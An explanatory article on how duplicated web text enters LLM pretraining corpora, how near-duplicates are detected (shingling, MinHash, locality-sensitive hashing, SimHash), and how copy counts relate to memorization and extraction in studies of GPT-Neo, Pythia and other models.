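# How Duplication on the Web Shapes What Language Models Memorize and Reproduce

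## Copied web text, training corpora and memorization

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of tokens and comes mostly from the public web. Most of that text appears only once, but some appears a great many times because people, publishing software and web crawlers copy it. Models tend to memorize the repeated text, which means they assign it a much higher probability than comparable text that was not in the corpus, and can sometimes output it word for word.

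Memorization has drawn attention mainly because of privacy and copyright. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, list leaked personal data, reproduced copyrighted works and inflated test scores among its harms. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. They also caution that nobody can yet say in general how much a model memorizes, or precisely when. Researchers do know that duplication is one of the factors that make memorization more likely, and a developer can change it before training starts. This raises the questions of whether the number of copies can predict what a model will reproduce, and whether a developer can control what it reproduces by managing the copies.

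### Why the same text recurs

News agencies sell one report to many papers, and newspaper groups share articles among their own papers. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at a different outlet. The true share is probably higher, since their sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the matching articles for many copies. They sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. Agency reports accounted for 52 pairs, sharing within one media group for 40, other licensed material for 22 and press releases for 8. In 27 pairs, the match was false because different stories appeared on pages with the same login notice or paywall text.

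Copies of news stories are often imperfect. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how central staff at the American wire services edited a story, local bureaus could edit it again, and newspapers then cut it to fit the available space.

Website templates repeat the same menu and disclaimer on every page, and many open-source licences require anyone who passes on the code to include the licence text. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the passages that still recur in a corpus after near-identical documents are removed. The long passages were mostly complete page templates, fixed disclaimers and large copied passages. The passages with fewer copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts.

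Programmers copy single files and fork, or copy, whole projects. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes a study by Lopes and colleagues of 428 million files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files. Saved versions of a project also duplicate code. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured 306 software projects and found that the full history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, because programmers usually change only a few lines at a time and every saved version repeats the unchanged lines.

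Some websites have mirrors, which are copies at other addresses. *Snorkeling in dark waters* (2025), a survey of sites on the anonymity network Tor, found some mirrors with small alterations and others that had been translated.

Crawling also creates many copies, because Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web snapshots supply much of the text in open corpora, repeatedly revisits the same addresses. Its snapshot for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion came from addresses it had never visited, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Some pages change between visits, but many do not. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) extracted 786 million documents from the web pages in 26 crawls of German academic sites and found 111 million distinct texts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media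 articles, kept only the latest version of the page at each address, which reduced its English set from 79 million articles to 21 million.

The rate of duplication varies across the web. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents an Armenian corpus, reports that its deduplication procedure removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents but 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. The paper attributes the difference to the Armenian news business.

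### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate matches another document or passage character for character or token for token. A near-duplicate, such as a news agency story reprinted without the agency's credit, differs from another text in a small share of its words or tokens. Some papers call this a "fuzzy duplicate". A semantic duplicate, such as a translation or paraphrase, has the same meaning in different words.

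Software finds exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text. To find near-duplicates, it usually estimates how many short runs of words two documents share. Metales and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on 200 articles. After they removed the credit, the first line and the last 30% of each article, the detector still linked 92% of these reprints to the originals. They then had three language models rewrite the same articles, keeping every fact, name and number, and the detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

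A program can therefore fail to match texts that a reader would consider the same. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish from before 1918, reports that a clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan in the old spelling share so few tokens that comparing runs of words misses the match. In Chopra's code histories, exact matching removed none of the 19 copies, since no two versions of a file are identical, while near-duplicate matching reduced them to about two.

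### From web page to training step

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI turned web pages into training data for its open language model of the same name. The paper's counts below cover the part of the corpus that came from Common Crawl.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, internal repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
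| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Distinct documents in the main training run | 3.15 billion |

Suppose forty newspapers publish the same agency report, and three snapshots each capture all forty pages. A given paragraph of the report then appears in 120 captures. (These numbers are invented, but the steps are those of Olmo 3.) The filters assess each page separately, so they may pass the report on one site and reject it on another. Suppose thirty pages pass, with three captures of each. If the pages have not changed between visits, removing exact duplicates reduces the ninety documents to thirty. Twenty-six of these differ only in their headers and footers, and the near-duplicate step keeps only the most recently crawled one. The other four are heavily cut versions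 of the report or local stories that include the paragraph, and they also stay, which leaves five documents.

The next step removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, keeping at least one occurrence of each. The developers ran this step separately on 57 portions of the corpus, so copies in different portions can both survive.

After deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, developers can still change how many times a model trains on a paragraph. The Olmo 3 developers sorted the remaining pages by topic and estimated quality, left out the poorest, and deliberately repeated the best up to seven times, which is called upsampling. If one of the two surviving documents that contain the paragraph falls into the lowest quality group and the other into the highest, the model trains on the paragraph seven times. If both fall into the lowest group, the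 model doesn't train on it at all.

The compilers of FineWeb, a large open web corpus, removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. In the example, near-duplicate removal would then instead leave five documents per snapshot, fifteen in all. The builders of a Portuguese corpus did the same and still removed an average of 40% of the pages remaining in each crawl, according to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025).

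So the number of web pages that carry a text is by itself a poor guide to its copy count, the number of times it occurs in the training data. Training can repeat rare material more often than it appears on the web. Olmo 3's pool of mathematical web pages held 34.1 billion tokens, and the training run drew 152 billion from it, equivalent to about four and a half passes over the pool. Developers can also train on a whole corpus more than once, which multiplies the exposures of every text in it, copied or not.

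### What one more copy does

During pretraining, a program feeds the model stretches of the corpus and computes, at every position, the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is near zero when the probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model that has processed enough text gives "cat" a higher probability than "chair" after "The dog barked at the".

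A paragraph that occurs *k* times in the corpus gets *k* such pushes per pass. They point in nearly the same direction because, after the first few words, the preceding text is the same in every copy. A near-duplicate pushes the same way except around the altered words. A paraphrase may strengthen the same facts but does much less to reinforce the exact sequence.

The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to that token, so a token at 0.5 gets fifty times the push of one at 0.99. Training on other text between copies also changes the weights. Satvaty and colleagues report evidence that models gradually forget examples from early in training, so copies spread over a long run also restore what the model has lost in between.

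Whether a model will output a whole passage depends on all its tokens together. For a passage of *n* tokens after a given prompt, the probability is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model assigns each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the probability of generating the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.005, less than a hundredth as high. A 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once requires four samples at 0.99 per token and about 580 at 0.9. This multiplication is one reason a moderate rise in copy count can have a large effect on verbatim output.

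Whether a passage is reproduced also depends on how the program chooses tokens. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. It therefore reproduces both passages every time, because any token with probability 0.9 is the most probable one.

### Measuring memorization

The simplest measurement of memorization is the model's average loss per token on a text. It takes one run of the model and works for any text. But a low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a list of the months, so it is evidence of memorization only if it is lower than the loss on comparable text from outside the training corpus.

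Extraction means getting the model to output the text. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and checks whether it outputs the next 50 exactly. Satvaty and colleagues call a passage "discoverably" memorized if it passes this test, and reserve "extractably" for cases where an outsider without the training data can find a prompt that works. Exact matching is strict, and they cite work in which also counting close matches doubled the amount of memorization found.

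Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model gives it. In the strongest versions, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this with 128 reference models per experiment. They scored the method by its AUC, the chance that a random training text ranks above a random text from outside the training data; guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.620 when they trained a small model once on a full dataset, and rose to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens. Texts from late in training were also easier to identify.

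These measurements can give different results for the same text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They could not realistically extract any of them, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Much of the gap between membership inference and extraction arises because membership inference depends on how much training raised a passage's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. Suppose training raises the probability of each of a passage's 50 tokens from 0.20 to 0.25. The whole passage becomes about 70,000 times as likely, which is strong evidence that it was in the training data, but its probability is still only about 10⁻³⁰, so the model will almost certainly never output it.

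Duplication can also make a membership test fail on text the model can recite. If a corpus holds a thousand copies of a licence, removing one barely changes the model, so a test for that copy may not detect it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count a sequence as a member if the corpus contains any sequence within a chosen distance of it.

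Even when a text is known to be in the training data, a model can memorize much more of it than anyone could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigned a higher probability than to anything in a comparable book it had not been trained on. Only 12.3% was in passages that a tester could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 tries. Users of a commercial chatbot may get even less because, as Lemley and Cooper note, such products can filter a model's output before anyone reads it.

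## How duplicate web pages are found and counted

The standard way of finding near-copies on the web comes from search engines of the 1990s. AltaVista, one of the first large search engines, began in 1995 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Soon after the first prototype was running, a colleague complained to the researcher Andrei Broder that variants of a single document often filled half of the first page of results. *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* (Broder, 2000) describes this complaint and the method that resulted. Builders of training corpora still use the method, with different settings.

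*Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) reported the first large count, using the 30 million documents in AltaVista's April 1996 crawl. It grouped near-copies into 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million documents. In 2.1 million of the clusters, with 5.3 million documents, all the documents were identical. The other 1.5 million clusters held 7 million documents, some identical and some only similar.

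These figures give two different percentages. About 41% of the documents had at least one near-copy in the crawl, but a search engine that kept one document from each cluster would delete only 8.7 million, or 29%. Later papers sometimes quote one kind of percentage and sometimes the other, which can make similar results look very different.

### Shingles, resemblance and containment

To compare two documents, a program first strips out the formatting and capital letters, which leaves a plain sequence of words. It then lists every shingle, or run of a fixed number of consecutive words. Broder and colleagues used ten-word shingles, but three-word shingles are easier to work through by hand. Take these two sentences:

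- A: The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday.
- B: The mayor opened the old bridge on Monday.

Sentences A and B each have eight words and therefore six three-word shingles. They share "the mayor opened", "mayor opened the" and "bridge on Monday". Sentence A also has "opened the new", "the new bridge" and "new bridge on", and B has the same three with "old" in place of "new". Together they have nine distinct shingles, three of which are shared.

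The resemblance of two documents, also called their Jaccard similarity, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in either:

r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in A. The two sentences differ in only one word, but their resemblance is 3/9, or about 0.33. It would be 0.56 with two-word shingles and 0.75 with single words. Long shingles make the measure sensitive to small edits, because changing one word alters every shingle that includes it. Short shingles make it insensitive to word order. Broder points out in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* that with single words, a document can have a resemblance of 1 to a scrambled version of itself.

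Containment measures how much of one document lies inside another. It divides the shared shingles by the shingles of the first document alone:

c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

Suppose a third sentence, C, reads "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday after two years of delays". It has eleven shingles, including all six of A's. The containment of A in C is therefore 1, while their resemblance is 6/11, or about 0.55. An article quoted in full on a much longer page also has high containment and low resemblance.

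### Clustering 30 million documents

Broder and colleagues estimated that checking every document against every other would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons. They avoided this by keeping only a sample of shingles and comparing only documents that shared a sampled shingle.

Their program converted each shingle into a 40-bit number, its fingerprint, and kept one fingerprint in 25. The choice depended only on the fingerprint, so the program either kept a given shingle in every document where it occurred or dropped it from all of them. The overlap between two documents' samples is therefore a fair estimate of the overlap between the full documents.

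The program then sorted all the kept fingerprints to group documents with the same shingle, and counted how many shingles each pair of these documents shared. It ignored shingles found in more than 1,000 documents, which were nearly all machine-generated text and could make unrelated pages look alike. Finally, it linked every pair with an estimated resemblance of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. The whole job took about 10.5 days of processor time.

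Linking pairs in this way can put quite different documents into the same cluster. If each of a paper's hundred versions closely resembles the next, all hundred form a single cluster, even though version 100 may have little in common with version 1. A cluster's size is therefore only an upper limit on the number of close copies of any one document in it.

### MinHash

Keeping one shingle in 25 leaves a very short page with few shingles or none. MinHash instead gives every document a signature of the same length. Its basic step is to put all possible shingles in a random order and record which of each document's shingles comes first. The table shows this step repeated three times for the sentences about the bridge.

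| Shingle | Found in | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mayor opened | both | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| mayor opened the | both | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| bridge on Monday | both | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| opened the new | A | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| the new bridge | A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| new bridge on | A | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| opened the old | B | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| the old bridge | B | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| old bridge on | B | 2 | 6 | 6 |

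In order 1, the earliest shingle is "opened the new" in A and "old bridge on" in B, which do not match. In order 2, "bridge on Monday" comes first in both, which is a match. In order 3, the earliest shingle is "mayor opened the" in A and "the old bridge" in B, which do not match. One match in three orders gives an estimated resemblance of 1/3, which happens to equal the true value.

The estimate works because, in a random order, each of the nine shingles is equally likely to come first overall. If the first one is among the three shared shingles, it comes first in both sentences and they match. If it belongs to only one sentence, the other has a different first shingle and they don't match. The probability of a match is therefore 3/9, which is the resemblance of the two sentences. For any two documents, the probability of a match equals their resemblance.

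Three orders are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Broder suggests about 100. With that many, the typical error is about 0.05 for two documents with a true resemblance of 0.5. In practice, a program passes the fingerprints through a fixed set of functions that scramble them and keeps the smallest result from each, which avoids having to shuffle every possible shingle.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

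A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to compare even by their signatures. Locality-sensitive hashing groups documents so that similar ones are likely to share a group, and the program then compares only documents that do.

FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to the FineWeb corpus, looks for near-duplicates by computing 112 MinHash values from each document's five-word shingles and dividing them into 14 buckets of eight. The program combines the eight values in each bucket into one code and flags two documents as near-duplicates if their codes match in any bucket.

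For a pair with resemblance *s*, each value matches with probability *s*, so all eight values in one bucket match with probability *s*⁸. The probability that a bucket fails to match is 1 − *s*⁸, and the probability that all 14 fail is (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The chance of flagging the pair is therefore:

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For example, a pair with a resemblance of 0.8 has a 16.8% chance (*s*⁸) of matching in any one bucket and a 92% chance of matching in at least one of 14.

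Other projects have chosen very different settings. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, used nine groups of 13 values in experiments on RedPajama-V2, a large open corpus of web text. For a study of the web in 2003, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, used six groups of 14 and required at least two groups to match. The same formulas give these chances of flagging a pair:

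| Resemblance | FineWeb2 | RedPajama-V2 experiments | Fetterly and colleagues, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 93% | 42% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 88% |

Shingle length widens these differences. If a website copies a 1,000-word article and changes ten widely spaced words, the two versions have a resemblance of 0.90 with five-word shingles, and FineWeb2's settings would almost certainly flag them. With the 13-word shingles that Weber and colleagues used, the resemblance is only 0.77, and their settings would flag the pair about a quarter of the time. So knowing that near-duplicates were removed from a corpus means little without knowing the settings.

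### Passages shared by different pages

All of these settings miss a passage copied into pages that otherwise differ. Suppose two 2,000-word pages share a 200-word passage and nothing else. Each page has 1,996 five-word shingles, and the passage accounts for 196 of them. The resemblance is 196 / (1,996 + 1,996 − 196), or about 0.05. Under FineWeb2's settings, the chance of flagging the pair is less than one in a billion. If the same passage appears on ten thousand such pages, all the copies will almost certainly remain.

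Lowering the threshold enough to catch the passage would also flag many pages that share only a menu or a few stock phrases. Measuring containment does not help much, because the passage makes up only a tenth of each page. Corpus builders who want to remove such passages need a tool that searches inside documents. One such tool is a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that starts there, so that repeated strings end up next to each other.

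Shared passages of this kind were common on the early web. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) removed the near-duplicate pages from two crawls, one from 2002 and one from 2004. They then sampled five-word phrases from each remaining page and called a phrase popular if it appeared in the samples of at least five pages. Popular phrases made up at least half of the sample from 44% of the pages in the older crawl and 29% in the newer one.

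Some of those phrases recurred without anyone copying them. Many online shops have a menu listing the American states in alphabetical order, and many site owners independently write "the product you are looking for". Other repetition was deliberate. One operator in Germany ran more than a million web addresses under 116,654 host names. To attract visitors from search engines, the operator filled the pages with grammatical German sentences in random combinations. The pages differed, but each sentence appeared on thousands of them. Training on such a site could expose a model to the same sentence thousands of times, even after a program had removed every near-duplicate page.

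### SimHash and pages built from templates

Pages generated from a template can cause the opposite error, in which a program flags two pages as near-duplicates even though the part that matters is different. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) measured how often this happened on 1.6 billion pages from Google's crawler. It compared shingling with SimHash, a method proposed by the computer scientist Moses Charikar.

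SimHash assigns each word a fixed random list of +1s and −1s. It adds up the lists for all the words on a page, position by position, and records a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. In Henzinger's version, each list has 384 entries, so each page gets a string of 384 bits. If two pages have nearly the same words, their totals are nearly the same and most of their bits agree. Henzinger counted a pair as near-duplicates if at least 372 bits agreed. Unlike shingling, SimHash ignores word order but accounts for how often each word occurs.

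An evaluator checked about 1,900 of the pairs each method flagged. A pair counted as correct if the pages differed only in trivial ways, such as a time stamp, a visitor count or the page's own address, or if both were entry pages to the same site.

| Pairs judged correct | Shingling | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 38% | 50% |
| Both pages on one site | 34% | 36% |
| Pages on different sites | 86% | 90% |

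SimHash did better overall mainly because 26% of its pairs came from different sites, compared with 8% of shingling's, and both methods were accurate on such pairs. On pairs from the same site, shingling was wrong far more often than it was right. SimHash was right about as often as it was wrong on these pairs, and the evaluator could not decide on the remaining 30%. Many of shingling's errors came from two databases, one of gene sequences and one of historic places in Herefordshire. Entries in the Herefordshire database were 1,000 to 2,000 words long and differed in about 20 consecutive words, so nearly all of their shingles were the same. SimHash rarely made this mistake, but it often wrongly matched pages from a British business directory that differed only in a phone number or a few other words. Henzinger raised the share of correct pairs to 79% by using SimHash to recheck the pairs that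 shingling had flagged, but this also lost about a fifth of the correct ones.

A search engine that merges two database entries hides one of them from its users. The choice is less clear for a training corpus. Keeping both entries trains the model on their shared template twice, and a large site may repeat that template a hundred thousand times. But deleting one may remove twenty words that appear nowhere else.

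### Counts for the web

The 2003 study by Fetterly and colleagues repeated the AltaVista count on a larger scale. They downloaded about 150 million pages every week for eleven weeks, starting in November 2002. In the first week, 57.3 million pages, or 38%, were very similar to at least one other page. The paper reports a figure of 29.2%, the share of the crawl that would be removed by keeping only one page from each cluster of similar pages. Under a stricter test that required all six groups of MinHash values to match, 22.2% of the pages could be removed as virtually identical copies.

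The share of removable pages was about the same as in 1996, but the later study used a much stricter test of similarity, so the underlying rate of duplication may well have been higher. In Henzinger's experiment, 25–30% of the pages had already been removed as exact duplicates, and only about 2% of the remaining pages had a near-duplicate. Henzinger noted that the totals depend heavily on the crawler, since some sites put a visitor's session number in the address, which makes the same page available at many different addresses.

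Most clusters were small, but a few were enormous. The largest consisted of 921,374 pornographic pages under 6,286 host names, all served by three machines. Another contained 201,869 storefronts for a health food company, identical except for the franchisee's name. A cluster of 92,629 pages that contained only the title "Untitled document" was spread over more than 31,000 machines, so many site owners had independently left the same default text.

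Clusters of around 100 pages were five to ten times as common as the general pattern predicted, and in every case that Fetterly and colleagues examined, the cause was a mirrored site. Over 90% of the clusters with exactly 108 pages came from Tucows, a software directory mirrored on about a hundred servers. Fetterly and colleagues also summarize a 1999 study in which Bharat and Broder looked for pairs of hosts with matching addresses among 180 million web addresses. Bharat and Broder found about 30,000 candidate pairs, downloaded some 20 pages from each, and confirmed almost 17,000 as mirrors.

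In all but the very largest clusters, 78% to 95% of the pages that were together in the first week were still together ten weeks later, depending on cluster size. Pages going offline seem to have caused most of the losses. A corpus that combines many crawls is therefore likely to collect the same group of copies from each crawl.

### Counts for training corpora

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora for documents with identical text. One was the Pile, a collection of 22 sources used to train several open models. Of its 210.6 million documents, 139 million fell into 64.6 million groups of identical documents. Much of this duplication was deliberate, because the Pile's compilers repeated most of the sources they considered valuable, including Wikipedia, which appears three times. In LAION-2B-en, a set of English image captions, 1.25 billion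 of 2.32 billion entries were duplicates, perhaps because short captions can easily match by chance. About half of the documents in the first version of RedPajama were duplicates.

The table makes these results comparable with the web counts. "Extra copies" are the documents that would be removed if only one from each cluster were kept.

| Collection | Kind of match | Documents with a copy | Extra copies |
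|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista crawl, 1996 | resemblance of at least 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Fetterly and colleagues' crawl, 2002 | very similar | 38% | 29% |
| Same crawl | virtually identical | 30% | 22% |
| The Pile | exact | 66% | 35% |
| LAION-2B-en | exact | 54% | 39% |

RedPajama-V2, a dataset of 113 billion documents in five languages, shows how much duplication accumulates over many crawls. Its documents come from 84 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2023. To find exact duplicates, Weber and colleagues went through the snapshots from newest to oldest and marked each document that matched one they had already processed. They report results for the 32.8 billion documents whose language was most like Wikipedia's. Removing duplicates left 20.8 billion, a reduction of 37%. English lost 41% of its documents and Spanish about 22%.

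Deduplication has removed larger shares of more recent corpora. Exact duplicates made up two-thirds of the filtered web documents for Olmo 3 and 86% of the documents from German academic sites. These figures are not evidence that the web has become more repetitive, because both projects combined dozens of crawls and German academic sites are a special case. The methods also differ. Weber and colleagues compared the raw text of each page, including menus, so a page with a new menu item counted as a new document.

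A corpus with no exact duplicates can still contain many near-copies. C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, had no exact duplicates because its compilers had removed them. But Elazar and colleagues noticed that certain document lengths were unusually common, and traced them to pages generated from templates. One group came from a phone directory whose pages differed only in the number.

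### The most copied texts

The most duplicated texts are rarely ones people would choose to read. The most frequent document in OSCAR, another corpus based on Common Crawl, is a notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered", which occurs 1.8 million times. In LAION-2B-en it is the caption "Front Cover", with a million copies, and in RedPajama it is a template for citing plant names, with 213,900. Many other duplicates are automatic messages from websites that refused the crawler access. The most frequent ten-token sequence in C4 is ten question marks, which occurs 9 million times.

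The most common five-word phrase that Fetterly and colleagues found in their 2004 crawl of the web was "4 5 6 7 8". Copyright notices and "powered by phpbb 2 0", a phrase from a program for running online forums, appeared further down the list.

The overall rate of duplication is a poor guide to how often any one text recurs. Two-thirds of the Pile's documents have an exact copy, but its clusters average just over two documents each, and the most frequent text occurs only about 3,800 times. A login notice in OSCAR occurs more than 400 times as often. Two corpora with the same percentage of duplicates can therefore expose a model to very different amounts of repetition.

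## The Pile: how the number of copies relates to what a model reproduces

To study how copying affects memorization, researchers need a model and the exact text it was trained on. Much of the early evidence comes from the Pile because it is public and several groups have trained open models on it. Researchers usually count how many times a passage occurs in the corpus, then check whether a model trained on that corpus reproduces it. These studies count exact copies of short passages, not of whole documents, so a paragraph quoted on a hundred otherwise different pages counts as a hundred copies. The researchers did not vary the number of copies themselves, which makes it hard to tell the effect of copying from the effect of the kind of text that people copy.

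### The log-linear curve

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. A random sample of the Pile would have contained very few heavily copied passages, so they grouped passages into narrow ranges of copy count, such as 724 to 861, spanning 2 to about 900 copies. They drew 1,000 passages of each length from every range. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and called the passage extractable if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly.

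The extractable share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the copy count *k*:

share extractable ≈ a + b × log₁₀ k

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and prompt length. Multiplying the number of copies by ten adds about the same number of percentage points from any starting number, so going from 2 copies to 20 adds about as many points as going from 20 to 200. On this measure, each additional copy adds less than the one before.

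Model size and prompt length also had large effects. Across the whole sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% when given 450. The extractable share can therefore differ widely between tests even when the copy count is the same. For passages with 100 copies, the paper reports 53.6% in one test, which used the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 150-token prompts, and 15.8% in another.

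These shares come from a sample chosen to contain a lot of copied text. When Carlini and colleagues drew 1,000-token passages at random from the Pile, the largest model reproduced the end of only 7% of them, even when prompted with the first 950 tokens.

A curve measured on one family of models may not hold for another. OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, was trained on a deduplicated corpus that only partly overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues did not have OPT's training data, so they could not tell whether deduplication or the other changes to the corpus explained the difference, or how many copies of each passage OPT had trained on.

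### A thousandfold increase from one copy to ten

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how often language models generate a given training sequence without a prompt. The models had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on OpenWebText or C4, two other web corpora. The researchers generated large amounts of text, looked for 100-character sequences from the training data, and scaled the results to an output as large as the training corpus. A model that replayed its training data would generate a sequence with ten copies ten times. These models generated sequences far less often than that, especially sequences with few copies.

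The paper reports that a sequence with ten copies in the training data appears in the model's output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. Later work often repeats this figure, which is an average over many sequences. The ten-copy sequence therefore appears about 100 times as often per copy. Since 1,000 is the cube of ten, doubling the number of copies would multiply the output by eight if the cube rule held exactly.

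But the figure compares different texts, and adding nine copies of a single text may have a smaller effect. Kandpal and colleagues also followed a model as it trained on the same corpus repeatedly. Doubling the number of passes, which doubles the model's exposure to every text, roughly tripled how often it reproduced texts at every level of copying. The cube rule would predict an eightfold increase. The gap may exist because extra passes also reinforce every competing text, or because the texts with many copies were easier to learn in the first place.

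### Why both curves can be right

The results seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of texts that a model can complete, and found that each extra copy has less effect than the one before. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a text, and found that each extra copy has more effect.

Suppose more copies raise the probability a model gives each token of a 25-token passage from 0.30 to 0.40. The whole passage becomes about 1,300 times as likely. Greedy decoding may still fail to reproduce it, because a token with a probability of 0.40 can easily rank second. The passage could therefore appear a thousand times as often in text the model generates freely without becoming extractable by greedy decoding.

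Extraction is a yes-or-no test for each passage. As copies accumulate, the model ranks every correct token first in more passages, and the extractable share climbs gradually towards its limit of 100%. Generation frequency starts close to zero and has much more room to grow. It is also an average, so a few texts can dominate it. If 999 sequences never appear and one appears 1,000 times, the average is one appearance per sequence.

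The relationship can reverse under a different definition of memorization. *Counterfactual memorization* is how much a model's performance on a text changes when that text is left out of training. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.39 between this measure and the number of near-duplicates, among the roughly 38,000 texts that had any. As with membership inference, removing one of many copies barely changes the model.

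### Forecasting which sequences a model will memorize

A developer with a few sensitive documents needs to know whether the model will memorize those documents in particular. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that took less compute to train could be used to predict this. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all trained on the Pile in the same order. For each training sequence, they gave a model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The largest model, Pythia-12B, did so for 1.62% of the sequences.

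The sequences memorized by a smaller model, or by Pythia-12B partway through training, served as a forecast of what the finished Pythia-12B would memorize. Precision is the share of forecast sequences that the finished model memorized, and recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the forecast included.

| Source of the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70-million-parameter model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
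| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia-12B, 16% of the way through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia-12B, 58% of the way through | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| Pythia-12B, 86% of the way through | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a smaller Pythia model memorizes a sequence, Pythia-12B almost certainly will too. But a developer who wants assurance that the large model won't memorize a sensitive text needs a forecast with high recall, one that catches most of what the model will memorize. The 1.4-billion-parameter model, about a ninth the size of Pythia-12B, failed to memorize 45% of the sequences that Pythia-12B memorized. Partly trained versions of Pythia-12B reached high recall only after most of the training compute had been used.

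GPT-Neo shows the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues report how many passages each model completed and how many of those another model missed. From these counts, using the passages the smallest model completed to predict which ones the largest would complete would have had a precision of 94% and a recall of 31%.

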